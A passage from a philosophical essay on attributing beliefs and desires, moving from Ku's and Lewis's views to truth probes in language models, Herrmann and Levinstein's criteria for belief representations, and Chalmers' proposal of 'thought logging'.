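Together, Ku's criteria deal with the extreme cases by adding a normative assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann said we must, but they don't settle ordinary cases so easily. For example, if someone pays more for chocolate after seeing an irrelevant high number, this could be a mistake or a change of taste. A commenter put this to Ku as "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku replied that a change in values is a distortion if it doesn't come from satisfying the person's own standards for deciding what to value. But the program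 also has to find these standards in the brain, and what it finds may depend on how much weight it gives to rationality compared with compression.

Lewis could say that such weights belong to the meanings of "belief" and "desire". We learn nothing new about the patient by adding them to the physical facts, just as we learn nothing new about her height by defining "meter". This is a good defense of the idea that we can define these words without using them. But for words as loose as "want", several definitions may fit common usage about equally well. Two people who chose different definitions could attribute different wants to the same brain, and examining the brain further would not show which of them was right.

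### Looking for beliefs in a network

Researchers who study trained neural networks are nearly in the position that Ku assumes, since they can record every number in a network while it runs. To look for beliefs, they often train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true sentences from false ones using only the network's internal activity as it processes each sentence. If the probe succeeds, that activity carries information about which sentences are true.

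The probe may have learned to detect something else. Suppose every true sentence in the training set is widely accepted and every false one is widely rejected. Then "true" and "widely accepted" have the same extension there, and no score on those sentences can show which of them the probe detects. This is the same problem as with "horse" and "horse or unicorn", except that here a researcher can often find real examples that separate the two, such as popular misconceptions.

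Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) and found that those trained on simple sentences often failed on sentences with "not" added. A probe that detects truth should reverse its output when a sentence is negated. The failure may be partly due to the network's limited ability, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more consistent results under negation in more capable models.

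Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting something inside a language model as a representation of its beliefs:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be well informed.
- Coherence: it treats related sentences consistently, for instance a sentence and its negation.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, so that beliefs about geography and arithmetic don't need different probes.
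- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to do.

They argue that relying on any one of these criteria alone leads to mistakes. Accuracy resembles Lewis's charity, and use resembles his rationalization. Researchers can test for use by changing the activity that the probe reads and checking whether the model's answers change to match. But a model that writes what people usually write might rely on a representation of what is widely accepted, which could also be fairly accurate, coherent and uniform. To rule out this possibility, researchers need tasks in which the model does better by going against popular opinion, such as predicting the result of an experiment that surprises most people.

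A probe also detects only what its designers trained it to detect. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposed the more ambitious aim of "thought logging", a running record of the relevant beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes in an AI system. This requires a method that produces the propositions itself instead of checking them against a list. One approach is to train a language model to take another network's internal activity as input and describe it in ordinary language.

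An English translation of what a network represents may be more specific than the evidence for it. Suppose Mary and Mike live together and share a phone number, and the translation reads "The user wants Mary's number". The network may instead have represented the user as wanting Mike's number. To find out, researchers would have to test the network on a case in which Mary has moved out and has her own number.
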